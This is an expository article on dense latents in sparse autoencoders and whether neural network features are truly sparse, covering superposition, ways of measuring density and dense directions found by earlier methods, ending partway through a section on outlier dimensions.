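# Dense components in neural network representations and the assumption that features are sparse

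## What it means for features to be sparse or dense

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. Much of the field assumes that a network's internal state on any given input is a sum of a few features from a very large set. Researchers call these features sparse because each one is absent from most inputs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the field's most common tool for finding features, enforce this assumption during training, yet they regularly contain units that are active much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) describes units active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense units may be by-products of the tool, or they may mean that networks carry some information on nearly every input, in which case the assumption needs amending.

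### Activation vectors and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision model of the kind discussed here reads an image as small square patches. For each token or patch, every layer of the network holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, usually several hundred to several thousand entries long. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to this vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer $\ell$ as

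$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block that works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, a quantity an early layer writes there stays available until a later layer adds its negative.

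Individual neurons, the single entries of an activation vector, are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. A feature in this sense is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. Each feature has a fixed vector, and the network marks the feature's presence by adding a multiple of that vector to the activations. A famous early example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction represented gender. The definition of a feature is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three candidates and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

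### The linear representation hypothesis

The sparsity assumption usually comes as part of a larger claim, the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it as three conditions. An activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries is a weighted sum of unit-length directions, $x = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i d_i$, such that:

- there are many more directions than dimensions, $c \gg n$;
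- the directions are nearly perpendicular, $|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon$ for every pair;
- few are active at once, so that at most $k$ of the weights $z_i$ are non-zero, with $k \ll c$.

The dictionary they fitted to the vision model DINOv2 has 32,000 directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about eight active on each image patch.

Other writers use the same name for a weaker claim. In Barez and colleagues' version, the hypothesis is only that concepts correspond to directions, either all concepts (the strong form) or some of them (the weak form). It does not limit how often a direction is active, so even a direction that is active on every token is consistent with it. Evidence of density therefore bears only on the sparsity condition.

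The sparsity condition has two forms, which differ in how much a few dense features matter. Fel and colleagues limit the total number of features active on one input, so five features that are always active and forty-five that are active only on some inputs satisfy a limit of fifty. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require every feature to be zero with probability at least $S$. One of their theorems replaces the training loss with a simpler expression that handles features one at a time, and it requires $1 - S$ to be no larger than one over the number of features. If even one feature is active on 30% of inputs, $S$ can be at most 0.7 for the whole set, and the theorem then covers at most three features.

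### Why superposition needs sparsity

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the storage of more features than that. It is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, and its price appears when a later layer, or a researcher, tries to read one feature back. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split such a readout into a signal, some cross-talk and a residual. If the directions $w_i$ have unit length and the reader simply projects the activation vector $h$ onto the feature's own direction, their formula becomes

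$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + w_i \cdot \xi,$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's true value and $\xi$ is whatever the sum of features leaves out.

Suppose every pair of feature directions overlaps by 0.1, with either sign, and an active feature has the value 1. The readout for an absent feature should be 0. With one other feature active, it is off by 0.1. With three active, it can be off by 0.3, and with ten it can be off by 1, which makes the absent feature look fully present. These larger errors are the worst case, where all the overlaps have the same sign. If the signs are random, the overlaps partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of active features, to about 0.3 for ten and 1 for a hundred.

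A single dense feature interferes differently. If it ranges between −5 and 5 with the same overlap of 0.1, it shifts every other readout by up to 0.5 on nearly every token. A fixed correction can remove the average shift but not its variation. Keeping the dense feature perpendicular to all the others prevents the interference but uses up a whole dimension.

Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, first made this argument with a very small network. Its input is a list of made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$ that weights its errors. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the network is trained to rebuild the list from them using the transpose of $W$, a bias and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features,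 two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network gives each of the two most important features its own perpendicular dimension and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four features as two antipodal pairs, in which the two features point in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged in a pentagon.

For a purely linear network the loss has a form that makes the trade-off visible:

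$$L \sim \sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2 .$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises as their directions overlap, and in the linear case it rises fast enough that storing an extra feature never lowers the total. With a ReLU, negative cross-talk adds no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero. This benefit depends on features rarely being active at the same time. If five features are each active independently 10% of the time, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

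The smallest case stores two on-or-off features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads them back as the positive and negative parts of $h$. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and both are read as off. If each is on independently with probability $p$, Shi and colleagues put the total expected error at $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for storing the first feature exactly and always reporting the second as off. At $p = 0.05$, sharing has a tenth of the error, 0.005 compared with 0.05. At $p = 0.6$, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.72 compared with 0.6. The break-even point is $p = 1/2$. It drops to $1/3$ if the alternative reports the second feature's average instead of zero, an improvement that Shi and colleagues mention but don't work through.

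A better decoder helps, but it cannot always recover the active features. Three feature directions spaced 120° apart in a plane allow perfect recovery when one feature is active, but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from an input with no active features. Shi and colleagues also collect results on how wide a layer must be. For one fixed linear readout that works on every combination of $k$ active features, the required width grows nearly as $k^2$. For a decoder that solves an optimisation problem for each input, it can grow in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

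The toy model therefore suggests that an important dense feature will get its own dimension, while sparse features share the remaining ones. This is an extrapolation, because Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all features in a run the same sparsity rather than mixing a few dense features with thousands of sparse ones. They also called it "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can respond to several things even when a network has enough neurons to represent each one separately.

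### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums, then finding features means finding the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for that job, which researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. Sun and colleagues write it in two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of non-negative numbers, the latents. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

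$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \text{(a sparsity term)},$$

averaged over a large sample of activation vectors. Three ways of enforcing sparsity are common. An L1 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the latents to the loss, which pushes small values to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity term. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that training adjusts for that latent, and the loss then charges for the number of latents still active.

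These rules limit or penalize total activity across latents, but none of them limits how often a particular latent may be active. In a TopK autoencoder with $k = 50$, a latent that is active on every token always takes one of the fifty places, and training will keep it there if it reduces the error by more than the sparse latent it displaces. The method therefore permits dense latents, although it was certainly not designed to produce them.

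Because latents cannot be negative, a single latent cannot represent a direction that the network uses with both signs. If the coefficient is +3 on one token and −2 on the next, the dictionary needs a second latent pointing the opposite way. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives from the conditions for an optimal autoencoder that a variable that is zero more than half the time gets one latent, while a dense variable gets two with opposite directions. An antipodal pair of dense latents may therefore represent a single line in activation space. In the toy model of 2022, an antipodal pair was instead two unrelated sparse features sharing a line, so the geometry alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

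Good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the network's features. Tang and colleagues show that a sparse dictionary can reach zero reconstruction error while none of its directions matches a true feature, even on synthetic data that satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly. Finding a dense latent in an autoencoder therefore does not by itself show that the network has a dense feature.

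### Three uses of the word "dense"

Researchers call a latent "dense" when it is often active, as measured by the fraction of tokens or patches on which it is non-zero. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1.

"Dense" can also describe a direction along which the activations vary on nearly every input. This is a property of the activations, so one can look for it without training an autoencoder. Such directions often occur alongside frequently active latents, but either can occur without the other. A latent may be active on 40% of tokens at such small values that it explains almost nothing. A direction may also vary on every token without having a dense latent, because the autoencoder has split its range into intervals and given each one a sparse latent, or has failed to reconstruct it. If a direction's coefficient is large but constant, the direction is present on every input but is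 part of the average activation. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts that average before training, with the stated aim of learning the variation rather than the shared offset.

Finally, a direction may be called dense because many neurons contribute to it. This does not affect the kind of sparsity discussed here. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the pair by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. As Barez and colleagues point out, sparsity here means that few features are active, and every entry of the activation vector can still be non-zero. Fel and colleagues found that their dictionary directions involve many neurons, and they considered this compatible with sparse coding. From here on, "dense" refers only to how often a latent is active or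 how constantly a direction varies.

### A mixed model, and how to test it

The natural alternative to a purely sparse account keeps the sparse sum and adds a few directions that are always in use. For token $t$,

$$x_t = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{r} b_{j,t}\, u_j + \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_{i,t}\, d_i + e_t .$$

The vector $\mu$ is the mean. The $u_j$ are a small number $r$ of directions that are always present, with coefficients $b_{j,t}$ that vary from token to token and may have either sign. The $d_i$ are the many sparse directions, with most coefficients $z_{i,t}$ equal to zero. The term $e_t$ is error. Setting $r = 0$ gives the sparse account plus the constant $\mu$.

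Constant, sparse and dense components each already appear in the literature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes activations as a constant vector plus a sparse sum. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified activation with no sparse part, only one direction with a fixed coefficient plus Gaussian variation over $k - 1$ others. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error term and repeats a suggestion by Gao and colleagues that some of the error that persists as autoencoders grow comes from activations with denser structure than ordinary latents, such as Gaussian noise.

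The stylised activation also shows a weakness in the mixed model, which assumes that only a few directions are dense. If always-present variation is spread over hundreds of directions, each carries only a small share of it. Using a latent for any one of them would do little to reduce the autoencoder's loss, so the variation ends up in $e_t$, where a count of dense latents would miss it.

Two ambiguities limit what any test can show. First, an antipodal pair of latents reproduces a term $b_{j,t}\, u_j$ exactly, with one latent for the positive values and one for the negative, so an ordinary autoencoder with a few dense pairs can fit the data as well as the mixed model does. However, each pair takes up a place in the sparsity budget on nearly every token. Second, the individual $u_j$ are less certain than the space they span, because rotating them within that space and adjusting the coefficients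 to match leaves the sum unchanged. Evidence for a dense subspace can therefore be strong even when the meaning of any one direction in it is doubtful.

The mixed model gains support if methods with no sparsity penalty find the same directions that the dense latents point along. It gains more if removing those directions from the activations and training a new autoencoder yields few dense latents, while removing an equal number of sparse directions does not have this effect. It would also help to find a direction whose coefficient follows a property that every token has, such as position. Sun and colleagues argue that position is always relevant to a language model's predictions, since the model needs information about how far into a sentence it is to place the full stop. An intervention along the direction would be even stronger evidence if it changed the network's output in the way expected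 from the direction's proposed meaning.

Dense latents that disappear with longer training, a larger dictionary or a different sparsity rule would count against the model of activations as a sparse sum plus a small dense term, because a property of the network should not depend on such choices. So would a dense latent that turned out on inspection to be several unrelated sparse features. Position can be hard to classify, because a network could represent it as one direction with a graded coefficient or as a row of sparse features, one for each stretch of the text, and only the graded version fits the dense term. The model would also fail if closer study kept finding more always-present directions, because the dense part would no longer be a small addition and the sparse sum would no longer be the main description.

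## How to measure density

Any test of the mixed model needs a rule for deciding which latents or directions are dense. The usual rule counts how often a latent is active. That count doesn't measure how strongly the latent is active, and it changes with the autoencoder and the text.

### Activation density and L0

Write $f_{i,t}$ for the value of latent $i$ on token $t$, in a sample of $T$ tokens. The latent's activation density is

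$$d_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_{i,t} > 0],$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the latent is active and 0 otherwise. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Both quantities count the same events, so L0 is the sum of the densities, and the share of it that comes from dense latents is

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, d_i > 0.1} d_i}{\text{L0}}, \qquad \text{L0} = \sum_i d_i .$$

This share can be large even when dense latents are a tiny part of the dictionary. For example, an autoencoder might have 16,384 latents, of which 105 are dense and fire on 20% of tokens on average. These 105 are 0.6% of the dictionary, but they account for an average of 105 × 0.2 = 21 active latents per token. If L0 is 70, that is 30% of the active latents. The other 16,279 latents account for the remaining 49, so they each fire on about 0.3% of tokens on average.

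The figure of 105 dense latents is realistic, but the 20% density and the L0 of 70 are invented. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents at the last layer that promote or suppress words with a particular first letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents at that layer, which implies about 105 in all.

The share of latents that are dense also depends on whether the total includes dead latents, which never fire. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, of which only about 12 million were live. Excluding the dead latents would make the dense share of that dictionary nearly three times as large.

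The cut-off of 0.1 is a convention, and conclusions can depend on it. Sun and colleagues repeated their counts at 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3. Some of the first five layers of Gemma 2 2B show a spike in the number of dense latents at cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1, but not at 0.2 or 0.3. They attribute the spikes to variability in autoencoder training rather than to differences between the layers.

Counting nonzero values also ignores their size. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) compare fifteen measures from signal processing. They object that L0 gives an infinitesimally small value the same weight as a large one, which makes it useless on noisy data. The usual fix is to count only values above some threshold $\epsilon$, but the count then depends on the choice of $\epsilon$. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns this threshold for each latent during training.

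### Frequency and strength together

The simplest measure to add to density is a latent's mean activation when it is active, $m_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid f_i > 0]$. Fel and colleagues plotted this against the number of firings for each latent in their DINOv2 dictionary. Most points fell inside a triangle, in which rare latents could be strong but frequent ones tended to be weak. Three latents lay outside it because they fired across the whole dataset at fairly low strength. A plot like this shows whether the dense latents are a separate group or the end of a continuum, which a cut-off cannot. Comparing latents this way requires decoder directions of equal length, since doubling a direction's length and halving its activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

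Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, combine frequency and strength in one number. Each latent's share of the total activation is

$$p_i = \frac{d_i m_i}{\sum_j d_j m_j}, \qquad F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

and $F$ is the number of equally used latents that would have the same entropy. In the illustrative autoencoder, suppose that all latents are equally strong when active and that the sparse ones are equally frequent. The sparse latents alone would give $F = 16{,}279$. With the 105 dense ones included, it drops to about 6,600.

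$F$ does not distinguish a latent with density 0.4 and strength 1 from one with density 0.04 and strength 10, because both have the same share. It also depends on the autoencoder. On small networks trained on an artificial parity task, Bereska and colleagues found that $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was at least 0.1, but kept rising at a penalty of 0.01. They recommend comparing only networks analysed with identical settings.

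Neither $m_i$ nor $F$ separates a constant contribution from a varying one. A latent that stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every token has a density of 1 and a high mean, but it contributes almost only to the average activation. Such a latent can be identified by its variance, $d_i\,\mathbb{E}[f_i^2 \mid f_i > 0] - (d_i m_i)^2$, which is close to zero. Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents whose directions align with the decoder's constant vector, so this case may well occur in practice.

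### Kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini scores

Sparsity scores describe how unevenly a whole list of values is distributed. For non-negative values $c_1, \dots, c_N$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, three common ones are

$$\text{Kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \left(\frac{c_j - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3, \qquad \text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_j c_j \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1},$$

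$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_j c_j}\left(\frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N}\right),$$

where $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. This version of kurtosis, excess kurtosis, is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and rises as the tails get heavier. The Hoyer score is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. For the absolute values of a long Gaussian vector it is $1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.20. The Gini score is 0 for equal entries and approaches 1 as one entry takes everything.

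If a latent is simply on or off, the scores follow directly from its density. For a list of 1,000 tokens they are:

| Tokens on which the latent is on | Excess kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 95 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 995 | 1 | 0.999 |

The Gini score here equals one minus the density. Kurtosis changes little as density falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the range of most interest here, then rises steeply below 0.1. Hurley and Rickard saw the same rise at low densities in a version of kurtosis that does not subtract the mean, and found it concerning.

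"Comparing Measures of Sparsity" judged each measure by six criteria. For example, moving value from a large entry to a small one should make a list less sparse, and duplicating the whole list should change nothing. Only the Gini score met all six. Hoyer failed only the duplication test, and that failure matters little for long lists. L0 met two. It gives [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] the same score, although the second list is more even.

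One of Hurley and Rickard's six criteria, that adding zeros to a list should make it count as sparser, is awkward for autoencoders. If the score is computed over all the latents on one token, dead latents raise it. Such scores also saturate. The Gini score is 0.996 when 70 of 16,384 latents are equally active and still 0.991 when 140 are, so L0 is easier to read.

Kurtosis differs from the other two scores because it subtracts the mean. Suppose a latent has the value 1 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the remaining 1%. Its density is 1, its Gini score is 0.08 and its Hoyer score is 0.23, all of which indicate a dense latent. Its excess kurtosis is 95, the same as if the latent were 0 instead of 1 on those 99% of tokens. Kurtosis is therefore suitable when the constant value is treated as part of the average activation, but it is misleading as a measure of how often the latent is active.

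A score also depends on which list of numbers it summarises. Fel and colleagues computed Hoyer scores for their dictionary directions, where each entry in the list is a neuron. The scores were slightly above the Gaussian baseline, but they don't measure how often a latent fires. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same score across the channels of an image classifier, one image at a time. It scores both the channels' activations and their contributions, which are estimates of how much each channel moves the output. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer. A unit can therefore be active on many inputs but have much effect on the output for only a few, which measures of activity alone cannot show.

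### One latent across inputs, or many latents on one input

Neuroscientists distinguish lifetime sparseness, which describes one neuron across many stimuli, from population sparseness, which describes many neurons during one stimulus. In a table with a row for each latent and a column for each token, lifetime sparseness describes a row and population sparseness describes a column. Activation density is a lifetime measure, and the number of latents active on a token is a population measure.

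The two forms of the sparsity condition differ in the same way, because Fel and colleagues restrict the columns and Tang and colleagues restrict the rows.

The average density across latents always equals L0 divided by the dictionary size, because both measures count nonzero activations. Beyond that, neither measure determines the other. For example, if a TopK autoencoder has 16,384 latents and keeps 64 on every token, L0 is 64 whether all the latents are active equally often, each with a density of about 0.4%, or the same 64 are active on every token and the rest are dead.

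With graded values, even the averages can disagree. A common score in neuroscience, which *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies in both directions to units of an artificial network, is

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2 \Big/ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}{1 - \frac{1}{n}} .$$

The $r_i$ are either one unit's responses to $n$ stimuli, which give a lifetime score, or the responses of $n$ units to one stimulus, which give a population score. If 99 units always respond with 1 and one unit always responds with 10, every unit has a lifetime score of 0, but the population score is 0.41 for every stimulus, only because one unit responds more strongly than the rest.

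The two kinds of sparseness also differ in recordings from real neurons. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports that in a visual area of primate cortex, mean kurtosis was 3.50 for single neurons across stimuli and 12.51 for the population on single stimuli. Normalising the neurons' responses did not eliminate the difference. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* likewise notes that the two kinds of sparseness correlate surprisingly poorly for some codes.

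### Tokens, patches, images and documents

A density figure also needs a unit, such as tokens or documents. If a latent fires independently on each token with probability $d$, it fires at least once in a document of $n$ tokens with probability $1 - (1-d)^n$. A typical sparse latent in the illustrative autoencoder, with a density of 0.3%, would therefore fire in 95% of 1,000-token documents. Real latents fire in clusters, which lowers this percentage, but many will still look dense when counted by document.

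In Fel and colleagues' set-up, DINOv2 represents each image as 261 tokens: 256 patches, a class token that stands for the whole image, and four spare "register" tokens. One latent fires only on the class token, and does so for every image. Its density is 0.4% by token, zero by patch and 100% by image. Fel and colleagues detect such latents by computing the entropy of each latent's activity across the 261 positions. The entropy is zero for a latent active at only one position and highest for one equally active at all of them.

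Latents with the same density can also behave quite differently. Suppose latent A fires on every token of a fifth of documents, and latent B fires on a fifth of the tokens of every document. Both have a density of 0.2 by token, but by document A's density is 0.2 and B's is 1. A is constant within each document and might mark the language of the text. B varies within each document, so it can carry information about individual tokens.

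Run lengths distinguish A from B. Sun and colleagues divide a latent's average run of consecutive active tokens by the average run expected if it fired independently on each token with the same density $d$. That expected run is $1/(1-d)$, or 1.25 tokens at $d = 0.2$. In documents of 1,000 tokens, A scores 800. B scores about 1 if its active tokens are scattered at random, but 160 if they are always the first 200 tokens of the document. In that case, only a comparison with token position would show that B depends on position rather than topic.

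Clustering also makes density estimates less precise than they would be if tokens were independent. In a sample of 100 such documents, or 100,000 tokens, a latent that fires independently on each token at a rate of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.001. For latent A it is 0.04, because the sample contains only 100 independent observations. The same caution applies when Bereska and colleagues treat each spatial position of an image layer as a separate sample, since neighbouring positions tend to be similar.

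Density also depends on the choice of text. A latent for computer code will be dense in a collection of programs and rare in a collection of novels. Sun and colleagues took the densities of their Gemma 2 latents from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. For the autoencoders they trained themselves, they computed densities on 100 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. That is plenty of data to measure the density of even latents like A, but only on web text.

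### Measures that need no autoencoder

The covariance matrix of the activation vectors has one eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ for each dimension, equal to the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. The participation ratio turns this spectrum into a number of dimensions:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

The participation ratio equals the number of dimensions when the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. Melander and colleagues instead count the principal components needed to reach 95% of the variance. The two measures can differ widely. In a space of 768 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of the others, the participation ratio is about 70, while reaching 95% of the variance takes 725 components. Plotting the eigenvalues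 is therefore safer than quoting either number.

A sparse feature and a dense one can contribute the same eigenvalue, so the spectrum does not measure density. For example, a feature that is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest has a variance of 0.99, and a direction with Gaussian variation on every token can have the same variance. The distribution of activations along each direction distinguishes the two, with an excess kurtosis of 95 for the first and 0 for the second. The spectrum is therefore useful for finding directions with a lot of variance, but a histogram of the projections is needed to see whether a direction varies on every token or only on a few.

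A Gaussian histogram, with its low excess kurtosis, can come from one dense feature or from many sparse ones. For example, a direction that overlaps equally with 1,000 independent sparse features, each on for 1% of tokens, has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.1, because the sum of many independent contributions is nearly Gaussian.

### How the autoencoder's settings change density

Suppose the activations along some direction follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a latent fires whenever they exceed a threshold. The latent's density is 50% with the threshold at 0, 16% at 1, and 2.3% at 2. So the same property of the network can appear as a very dense latent or a sparse one, depending on the threshold.

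When a direction is used with both signs, its density is split between the two latents of an antipodal pair. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most latents with a density above 0.1 have a partner that points the opposite way and never fires at the same time. Because the two never fire together, the density of the whole direction is the sum of their densities. If each fires on 8% of tokens, both fall below the usual cut-off even though the direction is used on 16%. Sun and colleagues' antipodality score can help find such pairs.

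Whether latents share a threshold depends on the type of autoencoder. BatchTopK, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes it, keeps the $b \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $b$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. After training, a single threshold for the whole dictionary replaces this rule. JumpReLU keeps a separate threshold for each latent, which *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* considers an advantage, at least in theory. Under a shared threshold, high-variance directions tend to get denser latents. With a threshold of 1, for example, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 produces a latent with a density of 2.3%, while one with a standard deviation of 2 produces a latent with a density of 31%.

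Plain TopK has no fixed threshold, so whether a latent fires depends on how strong the other latents are on the same token. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) replaced the TopK rule in a trained autoencoder with a constant threshold, chosen to keep the expected number of active latents at $k$. Explained variance fell only from 0.858 to 0.851. Reconstruction quality is thus a poor guide to whether individual densities have changed, because quite different sets of active latents can score almost the same. The paper also reports that an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations at every budget from 1 to 128 latents had lower firing frequencies than standard ones trained with $k = 128$.

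Dictionary size changes density even when L0 stays the same. With an L0 of 70, the average density is 0.43% for 16,384 latents and 0.21% for twice as many, so a cut-off of 0.1 (10%) is 23 and 47 times the average, respectively. A larger dictionary can also represent the same properties with different latents. Shi and colleagues point out that one latent for a combination of two properties requires less activity than a latent for each, and that a specific latent may replace a general one in some contexts. The general latent's density then falls, even though the property is as common as before.

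In another cited case, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. With so many latents sharing the direction, none of them had to be dense. An end-to-end variant, trained to preserve the network's later activations and output rather than the activations of the layer it was applied to, used only two latents for the cluster.

### Checks on a density figure

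One check is to train autoencoders with several L0 values and dictionary sizes and see whether the same directions keep reappearing, although density itself should change somewhat. Sun and colleagues made this comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for latents that align with the first principal component. These latents persisted at every setting and did not become much more common. The range of L0 needs some care, because *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an unsuitable L0 leads an autoencoder to learn the wrong features.

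Retraining with a different random seed shows whether a dense latent depends on where training started. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the space that dense latents span is robust to the seed, but the individual latents are not. Matching latents one by one across seeds would therefore understate the agreement. A fairer comparison uses the principal angles between the two subspaces, which are near 0° where the subspaces coincide and near 90° where they are perpendicular. This comparison needs a baseline because larger subspaces overlap more by chance. When Sun and colleagues compared layers this way, sets of 100 randomly chosen sparse latents gave median angles close to 90°.

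The third check removes the threshold. To find latents that track position, Sun and colleagues projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent had fired, because the direction might encode position even below the threshold. Kurtosis summarises the histogram of these projections. Cross-talk weakens this check, because other features overlap slightly with the direction, so the projection of even a very sparse feature is almost never exactly zero. A reasonable baseline is the projections onto the directions of sparse latents, which should show a narrow peak of cross-talk and a long tail where the feature is present. A broad hump with no such peak suggests variation on nearly every token, though many sparse features together could also produce it. Removing the directions and training a new autoencoder, as Sun and colleagues also did, is a more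 demanding test.

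## Dense directions found without sparse autoencoders

Before sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were common, researchers found directions with large values on most inputs, and some of these later reappeared as dense SAE latents. These researchers used averages, principal components and ablation, so a fault in autoencoder training cannot explain their findings. But a value can be large without varying across inputs, and an autoencoder can represent a constant value with its bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ instead of a latent.

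Ablation can distinguish the two cases, depending on the replacement value. Setting a coefficient to zero removes both its average and its variation across tokens, while setting it to its average removes only the variation, so any damage must come from losing that variation.

### The shared mean and word frequency

The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that in every set they tested, the mean vector's length was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' average length. After they subtracted the mean, about ten of the 300 principal components still had much more variance than the rest. The top two tracked word frequency.

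They then removed the mean and the top two or three components from the vectors, and compared the cosine similarity of word pairs (the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) with human ratings. Agreement rose on all seven test sets for word2vec vectors and on six of seven for GloVe vectors. The largest gain was on rare words, where the correlation for GloVe rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

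The common mean is a constant offset, while frequency is a signal that varies between words and has a value for every one. Mu and Viswanath counted each word once, but common words recur in running text, so their result does not give a density per token. Word vectors also have no later layers, so nobody could test whether a network uses these directions.

Activations in current transformers also have a shared mean, which is easy to mistake for a dominant component. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 600-million-parameter model with the Qwen3 design and computed the singular vectors of its activations, which are similar to principal components but computed without subtracting the mean. In a late layer, the cosine similarity between the mean and the top singular vector was about 0.99, and almost every token had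 a positive coefficient along the mean. Among the largest 0.1% of activation entries in deep layers, the mean's median share of the squared value rose during training from almost nothing to about 95%.

Large entries are a problem for training with 4-bit numbers because a few of them use up most of the available range. Cao and colleagues subtracted the mean and rounded it separately from the remainder, so that it no longer widened the range needed for the remainder. The resulting loss was 1.19% above that of 16-bit training, compared with 2.05% for an outlier-smoothing method from Nvidia. Most of the apparent top direction was therefore an offset that a bias term can absorb. The remainder in each dimension was close to Gaussian, which is compatible with dense variation but also with many overlapping sparse features.

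### Outlier dimensions

In some transformers, single entries of the activation vector are extreme. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ into one contribution per dimension:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the later layers, between one and five of the 768 dimensions dominated the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

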